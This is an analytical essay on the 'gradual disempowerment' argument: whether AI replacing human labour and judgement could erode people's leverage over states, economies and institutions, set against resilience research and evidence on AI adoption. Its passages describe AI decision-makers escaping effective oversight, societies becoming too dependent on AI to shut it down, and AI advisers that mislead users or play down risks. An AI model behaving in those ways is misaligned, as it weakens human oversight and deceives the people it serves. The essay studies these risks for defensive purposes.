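Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what would happen if AI replaced people throughout a society, including many of those who forced these corrections. They use "alignment" for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. Their argument consists of six claims:

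1. Large social systems, such as governments and economies, are fairly well aligned with human preferences, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
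4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

Implicit alignment means that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people's participation. A government needs taxpayers, so it has a reason to keep them productive. Even a totalitarian state needs loyal police officers and soldiers. Companies need workers, who use their wages to buy what companies sell. A cultural movement that destroyed its own followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate these constraints because nobody has ever seen a society without them.

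Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread harm to one another as easily as they can keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Protecting people in one domain can also make them more vulnerable in another. If AI took most jobs, a government might tax AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Citizens would then have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If it later postponed an election, people who protested might be risking their only income.

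### States that live on oil

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they allow a partial test of this idea. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments can listen to their citizens less when they rely less on their taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

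But countries with oil differ from others in many ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and found that growing reliance on resources didn't generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil production from foreign companies and kept much more of the revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

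The evidence therefore suggests that a government's need for taxpayers matters, but probably less than whether strong institutions exist before the oil money arrives. This is fairly reassuring for today's democracies. However, oil replaces only taxes. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, and their rulers still fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, for example, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra public spending. A state that used AI for policing and administration as well as revenue would depend on its people much less than any oil state does.

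### The shrinking share of pay

If AI were already replacing human work on a large scale, workers' share of national income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues note that the US share had stayed at around 60% for over a century. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

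The 60% and 50% figures aren't directly comparable, because the higher one also counts part of what self-employed people earn. On the narrower measure, the labor share was about 58% in 1970, and most of the decline since then came before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, production moving abroad, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms that employ few workers relative to their sales. AI may have contributed recently, but partly by raising the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power, which can lower the labor share without AI replacing any workers.

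Even if AI caused the whole fall in workers' share of national income, that fall would be only a rough guide to how much leverage they had lost. Power station workers earn a tiny part of a country's income but could black it out by refusing to work. Researchers could measure leverage better by counting the essential services that could run for a month without their staff, and tracking whether that number is growing.

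### Would people fight back?

The sociological objection to the gradual argument is that people won't put up with losing their agency. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the danger. They leave out conflict, political movements and backlash, which could hold it back, and so treat the public as onlookers. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

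In Jedlička's account, people respond to what they believe AI will do to them, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will. A forecast of disempowerment could instead prove false if enough people believed it and acted to prevent that outcome. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before the AI exists. People who depend on the AI industry for a living might form one political bloc, and those who have lost work or autonomy to it another.

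He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries regulate AI differently. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the effects there, and China's Communist Party can restrict the technology. The Chinese example only partly supports him, because party control might slow the spread of AI but would hardly protect ordinary people's influence over the state.

Some historical evidence supports Jedlička's argument. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. He accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged the labourers' revolt the most effective machine-breaking movement, because threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. Today's displaced workers are often highly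 skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won contract rules on AI, including one that bars studios from requiring them to use it.

Jedlička overstates his case when he says Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback. They discuss votes, strikes, boycotts and the threat of revolution, and argue that AI will weaken each. They also expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička acknowledges their point about surveillance but thinks Kulveit and colleagues give conflict far too little attention.

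They disagree mainly about timing. The writers won because the studios needed scripts. If software could have written equally good ones, the studios could have waited for the writers to run out of money. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed while people can still withhold something others need, and Jedlička can't promise that it will come early enough. He accepts that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will be lucky again because they have escaped technological traps before.

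### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

Another objection is that AI would help people keep control. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, argues this in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He assumes that developers have learned to make AI systems that are honest and do what their users want. Presidents and heads of AI companies could then ask these systems whether they were on course to lose control, and would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. Since only a few countries and companies lead in AI, he thinks they could probably agree to hold back.

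Davidson points out that such leaders would face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single prisoner's dilemma. The two insurers in the earlier example show why. Each earns 10 a year if both keep human review, 13 if it alone drops review, and 7 if both drop it. If one insurer's cheating makes the other drop review for good, cheating gains 3 this year and loses 3 in every later year. With *d* as the value an insurer places on next year's profit relative to this year's, cooperation can last if

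*d* ≥ (13 − 10)/(13 − 7) = 0.5.

Most firms value next year's profit far more than half as much as this year's. But the agreement fails if rivals can cheat secretly, or if one year's lead is enough to win for good, as governments racing for military AI may fear.

Davidson also sees the slow pace as an advantage, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have better AI to help them solve it. Even if human labour became worthless, he expects people to keep owning capital and receiving income from it, with AI systems investing on their behalf. Most of that income might go to very few people, so he thinks extreme concentration of power is the more likely result. He guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

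This is a good reason to doubt total disempowerment, but a much weaker reason to think societies could still correct their mistakes collectively. Most citizens would gain little if a few dozen other people still had influence. Davidson accepts that governments could lose their reasons to serve citizens whose work they no longer need.

In reply to criticism of this kind, Kulveit has questioned whether formal power would remain real power. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power openly, through civil war and revolution. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the institution, its leaders might end up approving whatever the systems proposed, but if they served the president personally, the country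 would be close to a dictatorship.

People may also not want the truth. Arguing against his own view, Davidson describes a scenario in which most people choose AI systems that play down the risks, and dismiss studies showing that these systems mislead them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, which makes this scenario easier to imagine.

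Robodebt went ahead despite an accurate warning from the government's own lawyers, which officials left out of the paper that went to Cabinet. A truthful AI adviser might have helped, but only if the minister had wanted to know whether the scheme was legal and asked.

The same adviser could have done far more for the recipients by telling each of them that the debt probably had no legal basis, finding the old payslips in their email and drafting an appeal. If most of the 433,000 had appealed, the department could not have kept dropping awkward cases one at a time. AI advisers could therefore strengthen three of the four conditions by helping people notice a fault, explain it and object. They would strengthen the fourth, leverage, only if a tribunal could still cancel the debt and the department still had to obey.

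### The reaction in 2026

So far, the public response to AI fits Jedlička's picture better than one of passive onlookers. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), supporting tools to control the speed of AI development.

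These people have noticed a problem, can explain it and are free to object. It is less certain that they will correct anything, since the lawsuits are undecided and Guterres can't compel any government to act. They also have leverage that people in a more automated society might lack. The attorneys general can go to courts whose orders companies obey, and the employees do work that their companies still need. Their protests are good evidence that correction still works to some extent, but not that it would work after people had lost that leverage.

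Some indirect evidence comes from comparing people who already have more leverage with people who have less. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set the A-level grades that decide university places. The model lowered nearly 40% of teachers' recommended grades. Students protested, and the government abandoned the model four days after publishing the results, whereas Robodebt's recipients waited more than three years for a similar reversal.

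The students came from families of every class and political party, and many of their parents could vote. It also helped that they all got their results on the same morning, so they could see at once that others were affected, while Robodebt's letters reached people separately over several years. The government also had the teachers' grades on file and could undo the mistake by using them.

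## Resilience and the ways it can fall behind

England's government was able to drop its grading model in four days partly because it still had the teachers' grades. A society that has something to fall back on recovers more easily from its mistakes, which is part of what people mean by resilience. Premise 5 is that resilience grows too slowly to make up for what delegation takes away. Whether this is true depends partly on how resilience is defined, and researchers define it in several ways.

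### Returning, persisting and adapting

In everyday use, resilience means getting back to normal after a shock. A benefits agency is resilient in this sense if it is paying claimants again the morning after a power cut. This definition is easy to apply, but it assumes that normal is worth returning to. An Australian department would have counted as very resilient if it had resumed sending Robodebt letters within an hour of a computer failure, even though many recipients did not owe the money the letters demanded.

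The ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) used "stability" for a system's ability to return to an equilibrium, and "resilience" for its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its parts. His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that has devastated forests in eastern Canada six times since the early 1700s and is extremely rare in between. The outbreaks make the forest very unstable, but they also allow it to keep all its species. They kill mostly fir trees, which would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch, and young firs then grow back. Holling warned that managers who think only about equilibrium may achieve the opposite of what they intend. By analogy, a country that votes out its government every few years is less stable than a one-party state, but it may well be more resilient.

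Holling and other ecologists refined the idea in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social-Ecological Systems* (2004), describing a resilient system as one that can reorganise itself after a disturbance and still keep essentially the same function, structure and identity. In a 2010 article reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, Carl Folke and colleagues distinguish adaptability, which lets a system adjust along its current path, from transformability, which lets it move to a new one.

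In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define resilience as the capacity to adapt, and acknowledge that the term has other standard meanings. By adaptation they mean reducing the harm society can expect from AI, given what AI can do and how widely people use it. Under this definition, a society can be resilient to a hazard it has never faced if it is good at recognising new hazards and responding to them.

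Resilience in Premise 5 includes withstanding harm, recovering from it and adapting. The capacity to adapt matters most to the gradual argument, which involves no single shock to recover from. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, worry that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, since technology companies already use the word in promotional material and to argue against regulation. Calls for resilience can also make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else responsible for adjusting to it.

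### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to its effects into five stages: someone develops the system, it spreads, people use it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Governments and companies can intervene in the first two stages by changing the AI or restricting who gets it. Interventions in the last three stages are adaptation, which is like building flood defences rather than cutting carbon emissions.

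Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions on AI itself to become less practical as it gets cheaper to build. In 2020, training GPT-3, an early large language model, was estimated to cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

One of their three worked examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which nobody intends harm. Institutions increasingly rely on AI because it seems cheaper or better, until AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective oversight. This reliance can compound, because people who can no longer check an AI system's work may need AI auditors to do it.

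| Type of adaptation | What it aims to reduce | Examples for AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Risky use of AI | Limit automation in some government roles and industries until the systems have proved trustworthy, as with trials of new medicines |
| Defence | Harm from that use | Require human oversight of certain decisions, audit provisional decisions before acting on them, protect whistleblowers |
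| Remedy | Wider effects of the harm | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, share reports of incidents between institutions |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these defences as illustrations and don't claim they would work. Avoidance looks the most promising, because it applies before an institution depends on the AI. Several need attentive human overseers, who are hard to find. An agency can remove an AI decision-maker only if somebody else can make the decisions.

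To keep adapting, a society has to repeat a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure how well they work, which leads back to the first step.

In this account, a society is resilient if it can carry out this cycle well. In the Robodebt case, the cycle got stuck at the third step because officials didn't act on their lawyers' warning.

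Resilience can fall behind in three ways. New hazards may arrive faster than a society can adapt to them. Delegation may use up the skill, attention and leverage that people need in order to adapt. Or an automated system may become so resilient that people can no longer change it.

### Hazards that arrive too fast

A result from the study of queues, which John Little proved in 1961, helps with the problem of speed. If λ is the average rate at which things arrive, and *W* is the average time each one stays, then the average number present is

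*L* = λ*W*.

If thirty customers an hour enter a shop and each stays ten minutes, there will be five customers in the shop on average. The same arithmetic applies to hazards a society has yet to adapt to. Suppose adapting to a new hazard takes ten years. If a new one arrives every five years, an average of two will be unresolved at any time, and if one arrives every year, the average rises to ten.

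Unresolved hazards can make one another worse, so ten may be more than five times as bad as two. For example, a wave of convincing fake videos would be more dangerous if newspapers had just lost most of their income to AI search tools. Ten hazards form 45 pairs that could interact in this way, compared with one pair for two hazards.

Little's law also has reassuring implications. It assumes that, over the long run, society resolves hazards as often as new ones appear, so the number unresolved stays at ten rather than growing. If people learned to adapt in two years instead of ten, a new hazard every year would again leave only two unresolved. A long wait also matters less for some hazards, which do little damage while people work out what to do.

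Past adaptation has often been slow. Bernardi's blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century. They began to fall around 1970, even though the number of cars kept growing, because of measures such as seat belts, airbags, speed limit enforcement and less tolerance of drink-driving. In Britain, a car first killed a pedestrian in 1896. Annual road deaths reached their peacetime peak of almost 8,000 in 1966, and drivers and front-seat passengers did not have to wear seat belts until 1983. Britain now has fewer than 2,000 road deaths a year.

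The response to smoking also took decades. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but England didn't ban it in enclosed public places until 2007. In both cases, people understood the danger and had a remedy long before they used it. Most of the delay came from disagreement, habit and, with smoking, industry opposition. A society that decided faster could therefore have greatly shortened *W* without any new science.

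AI may be harder to adapt to than cars or cigarettes. Governments can count road deaths, but AI's part in a harm is often indirect and spread across many events, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. Adaptation is also underfunded, because its benefits are shared so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the UK AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4 million in grants for projects to safeguard societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

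### A century of technology in ten years

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if hazards arrived much faster by imagining the technology and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped negotiate, later wrote that a decision in twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

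The thought experiment is worrying because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that technology speeds up while people and many institutions don't. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would run faster but end in the same place. They compare the uneven speedup to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of new technology before the next election. In the invented example, one hazard every five years would become two a year, and if adaptation still took ten years, twenty hazards would be unresolved at once.

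MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could cause such a speed-up by doing research. They estimate that, if current trends continue until AI research effort matches human effort, it would then grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human effort. They expect progress to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where researchers need expensive or lengthy experiments. Critics who think AI will spread slowly through the economy doubt that society would have to absorb so much change so soon.

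The assumption about institutions is partly right. AI could help a regulator analyse evidence and draft rules in days instead of months, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help a lot. But they expect human brains and institutional timetables to remain the bottleneck. Some of those timetables also exist for good reason. A public consultation, for example, lasts weeks so that busy people can hear about a proposal and object to it.

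An institution can also speed up by leaving people out. A parliament could keep pace with almost any rate of change if AI systems drafted its laws, debated them and cast the votes. It might clear its backlog of hazards this way, but the public would lose much of its influence over how it dealt with them.

### Using up the capacity to adapt

The fish of the Great Lakes are one of Holling's examples of resilience that declined unnoticed. People fished for lake trout for many years without obvious signs of trouble. But the fishing left the trout less and less able to withstand a shock, and the population collapsed after a parasite, the sea lamprey, arrived. Holling thought that if the lamprey hadn't caused the collapse, something else would have.

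Delegation could also weaken a society's capacity to adapt. People need attention to notice a new hazard, skill to work out a response and leverage to get it adopted. A public agency that hands its work to AI may lose some of all three while its services stay as good or improve, and may discover the loss only when something unusual happens. There is some evidence that individuals lose skills this way, but nobody has shown that a society loses its capacity to adapt.

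A small loss of capacity could have a large effect over time. Suppose one new hazard arrives each year and a society can resolve up to 1.2 a year, which is enough to keep up. If delegation reduces that capacity by a quarter, to 0.9, the backlog will grow by one hazard every ten years, without limit, even if hazards arrive no faster than before. Little's law would no longer apply, because it assumes that hazards leave as often as they arrive.

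Simons and colleagues suggest another way delegation could weaken adaptation. Members of a human team bring different knowledge, experience and personalities, which slows the team down but also helps it notice problems and correct course. A group of AI agents may have much less of this friction, and so may carry a bad idea through. A harmful project that once needed hundreds of willing employees might need only a few people and enough computing power.

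Delegation could also increase the capacity to adapt. If AI does an agency's routine work, its best staff may have more time for unfamiliar problems, and AI can help with some of those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software and reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Whether society gains more capacity from such tools than it loses through delegation is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by field. Software security could easily gain. An agency that relies on AI to find problems with its AI is in a weaker position, because the same flaw might affect both systems.

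### When people can't change the system

Resilience in Holling's sense isn't always good. On many dry grazing lands in the western United States, cattle and fire prevention allowed shrubs and trees to replace the grass. A 17-year experiment showed that, once the trees were large and dense enough to take most of the water, removing the cattle didn't bring the grass back. Restoring the grass required clearing the trees. The new landscape was also resilient, which made it hard for ranchers to restore the old one.

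An automated system could become resilient in the same way. Suppose a benefits agency runs its AI in three data centres, so that a fire in one doesn't interrupt payments. Over the years, the tax office, hospitals and landlords connect their own systems to it, and the agency closes its local offices. A new minister who dislikes how the AI treats disabled claimants can still order staff to switch it off, but millions of people would then go unpaid. Fixing whatever led the agency to delegate, such as a shortage of staff or money, wouldn't restore the old arrangement, just as removing the cattle didn't restore the grass.

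This problem comes from dependence rather than from the spare data centres, whose designers can give all three the same off switch. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) counts it as an accidental loss of control if people become too dependent on AI to collectively decide to shut it off. He also argues that leaders will hesitate to order an emergency shutdown if they expect it to do great harm. He therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and power systems for a shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to act if they know the harm will be manageable.

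Making automated services more reliable can leave organisations less able to cope when those services fail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. In Australia alone, it affected banks, airlines, police and the media, and cost more than A$1 billion. Organisations naturally respond to such an outage by making their systems less likely to fail. If they succeed, they have less reason to keep the paper forms and trained staff that would let them manage without those systems.

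Dependence on a system is much less dangerous if people can still change it as it runs. Modern societies can't switch off their electricity, for example, but few people think it controls them. Voters and regulators can change who owns the grid, what it charges and which fuels it uses while the power stays on. The minister would be in a far better position if her staff could rewrite the rules for disabled claimants without stopping anyone's payments.

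### Coping and changing course

Road safety also shows the difference between coping with a technology and keeping the power to reject it. Societies became much better at preventing road deaths, but many built suburbs where it is hard to live without a car.

Tauchnitz (2026), an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, distinguishes two kinds of resilience in an essay about AI. "Adaptive resilience" is the ability to stay functional under pressure and adjust to new conditions, and "agency-based resilience" is the ability to judge, contest and change those conditions. Societies need both, because people who can't cope break down under stress. But she fears that AI will strengthen people's ability to cope while weakening their ability to change course, making them "more resilient to conditions that should not be endured".

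She gives three reasons. People who let AI judge what is relevant or credible get less practice at judging for themselves. AI can remove the frustration that has often driven people to demand change. And when officials can blame a model for a harmful decision, people are more likely to comply than to contest it.

AI advisers may help people to hold institutions to account, but they could also remove the frustration that drives people to do so. Suppose Robodebt recipients had had AI assistants that quietly got their debts cancelled. They would have been much better off, but few would have been angry enough to talk to a journalist or a lawyer, and the department might have kept sending unlawful letters to people without assistants for another ten years. An assistant that told its users how many others had received the same letter would avoid much of this problem.

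Tauchnitz offers an argument without data, and comfort doesn't always make people passive. In many democracies, poorer people vote less than richer ones, which suggests that hardship can discourage political action too. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) defines resilience as the capacity to absorb disruption while preserving both effective action and human agency. It reports that training can improve resilience in general, but that evidence about the specific effects of AI is still emerging.

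Her essay is one of more than 200 that Anderson and Rainie (2026) collected at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. They also surveyed 386 experts between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56% expected it eventually to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activity and decisions. The experts were almost evenly divided on how resilient most people would be in adjusting to it, with 43% expecting them to be somewhat resilient and 10% very resilient, while 36% expected only a little resilience and 9% expected none.

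These figures describe the people who answered and can't be generalized to all experts. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) calls the survey a "non-scientific canvassing". The Center invited more than 4,000 people it had chosen and encouraged them to share the link. Fewer than one in ten replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. About 330 to 360 people answered each question, and 62% of those who gave a location were in North America. A forecast about "most people" over a decade or more would be very uncertain even with a perfect sample.

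The wording of the survey question matters as much as the sample. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked how resilient people would be in adjusting to AI's role in everyday life, which is closer to asking whether they would cope than whether they would change course. An expert who expected everyone to submit happily to AI could reasonably have answered "very resilient". According to the Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), many of the essays predicted passive acceptance, and loss of human agency was the experts' greatest worry. Some disagreed, including the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer, who predicts that "this will be our finest moment" and expects people to cope remarkably well, as they have before.

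### Measuring resilience

Opinions about the future are a poor substitute for measurement. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a method for measuring a country's resilience to risks from AI. They divide the indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability:** conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
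- **Coping capacity:** resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures that reduce future harm, such as training more security specialists.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia and found that different indicators could give very different impressions. Australia ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity in one international index, but had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It was in the top tier of a global cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. They didn't combine the indicators into an overall score, and without a baseline they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough.

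Separate scores can also miss how one failure causes another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

The trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but decided the definitions they needed "remain underdeveloped". They also left over-reliance on AI and the loss of skills to future work. Their indicators therefore provide very little evidence about whether delegation is eroding the capacity to adapt.

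Simons and colleagues have since applied the method to companies that supply AI agents. They chose 16 indicators, such as how much agents can do without approval, how quickly people can stop them, and whether the company repairs the harm they cause. They examined 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents were strongest where resilience fitted the company's products, such as security software and controls on agents' identities. They were weaker on emergency shutdowns, public reporting of incidents and help for people whom agents had harmed. But public documents may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of what a company does. Nobody has yet tested whether companies that score well on these indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

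The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on whether measures to build resilience work against risks from AI. No one appears to have measured how long a whole country takes to adapt to AI hazards, or whether that time is getting longer.

Governments could begin to check whether their agencies are keeping up by having each one keep a register of known hazards, which could be done fairly cheaply. By Little's law, if the number of outstanding hazards is roughly steady, dividing it by the number added each year gives the average time to resolve one. An agency with 40 outstanding hazards that adds eight a year therefore takes about five years to resolve each one on average. A rising total would show that the agency was falling behind. The register would be misleading if staff had stopped noticing new hazards, because the list could then be short even if many hazards remained.

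Practice runs would help tell these apart. Each year, a benefits agency could plant a few new kinds of fault in a copy of its system and record how long staff took to find and fix them. It could also ask staff to decide a sample of claims without AI for a week, and to change one of the AI's rules while payments continued. If each exercise took longer than the last, the agency, unlike the Great Lakes fishermen, would have a warning that its resilience was declining.

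## Whether adaptation can be made fast enough

A warning that resilience is declining helps only if people still have time to act on it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that they usually will have time. By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. Those effects could still be major, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

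### The case for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of technological change. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies build products with it, and people change how they work. Inventions can come quickly without speeding up the last stage. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers.

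Adoption should be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, as in hospitals and courts, because professionals, regulators and insurers want evidence before they rely on a new tool. Premise 1 would then come true slowly enough for institutions to learn from early failures while they still had staff who knew how to do the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to many ways of controlling AI, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers. People who discuss control often consider only two others: giving AI the right aims and having a person approve its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they expect firms to want control for commercial reasons, because AI that makes too many mistakes isn't worth using.

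Self-driving cars offer some support for this. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding. But the harm Cruise's car did was public, and the company suffered for it. An insurer has much less reason to improve its software if the customers it wrongly refuses never sue.

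Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's dangers and to build resilience against them. They argue that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### How fast people are adopting AI

The economic evidence for 2026 mostly fits the essay. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers but agrees that it has been slow to affect jobs. Thompson noted that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that looked easy to automate.

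Agents are spreading faster than that suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the use of agents rose sharply in 2025 and into 2026. Revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year. But the document also identifies doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to adoption, the kind of constraint Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

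Software is the clearest test so far. Narayanan observes in a September 2026 note that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but their output has grown only moderately, they still need engineers, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects other work to follow the same pattern.

This is good evidence that AI's economic effects can lag behind its abilities. It is much weaker evidence against the gradual argument, which is about who makes decisions, not how much the economy grows. Narayanan says that in about a year, companies went from hoping AI would write their code to having it do so. A company can delegate a lot to AI, gain little from it, and still find it hard to go back.

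Adoption isn't always slow in high-stakes settings either. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes a tool from Epic, a medical records software supplier, that warns doctors when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A total of 170 hospitals and care providers adopted it from 2017 onward. The US medicines regulator didn't have to review it first, and no central body monitored how well it worked. A 2021 study found that it missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis.

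Clinicians may not rely on a tool even after it is installed, however. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* re-examines twelve published cases of AI in clinics, including a newer version of Epic's tool. It describes clinicians who acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them, and who work around the AI's recommendations even when the model is accurate. These habits protect patients when a tool is bad, but they also keep patients from benefiting from a good one and make adoption look more complete than it is.

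Some laws slow adoption, but governments can remove them quickly. New Zealand passed its law on automated benefit decisions under urgency. The European Union has postponed its oversight rules for most high-risk systems, but organisations can keep adopting those systems in the meantime.

Narayanan has since made the limits of his view more explicit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In his September note, he calls the need for human work in AI development "a good thing" because it gives people enough points of contact with the process to stay in control. A fully autonomous cycle, in which each model builds its successor without people,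 could remove those points of contact.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues share Narayanan's view that people can keep institutions responsive partly because the institutions need them. Narayanan expects that need to last because he thinks some work will always be too hard to specify as a task for AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove it.

### Time for defenders to prepare

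The other gap in the slow-adoption argument is that it doesn't cover attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a criminal can use a new AI capability immediately, without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. They therefore rely on resilience against misuse, so it matters how long defenders have to build it.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. The first system with a dangerous ability usually costs a great deal to build, so only a few companies have one. The cost of matching it then falls quickly, and a couple of years later a powerful home computer can often run an equivalent system. In the meantime, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

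Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner expects restrictions on access to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Governments can still lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying wide availability, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

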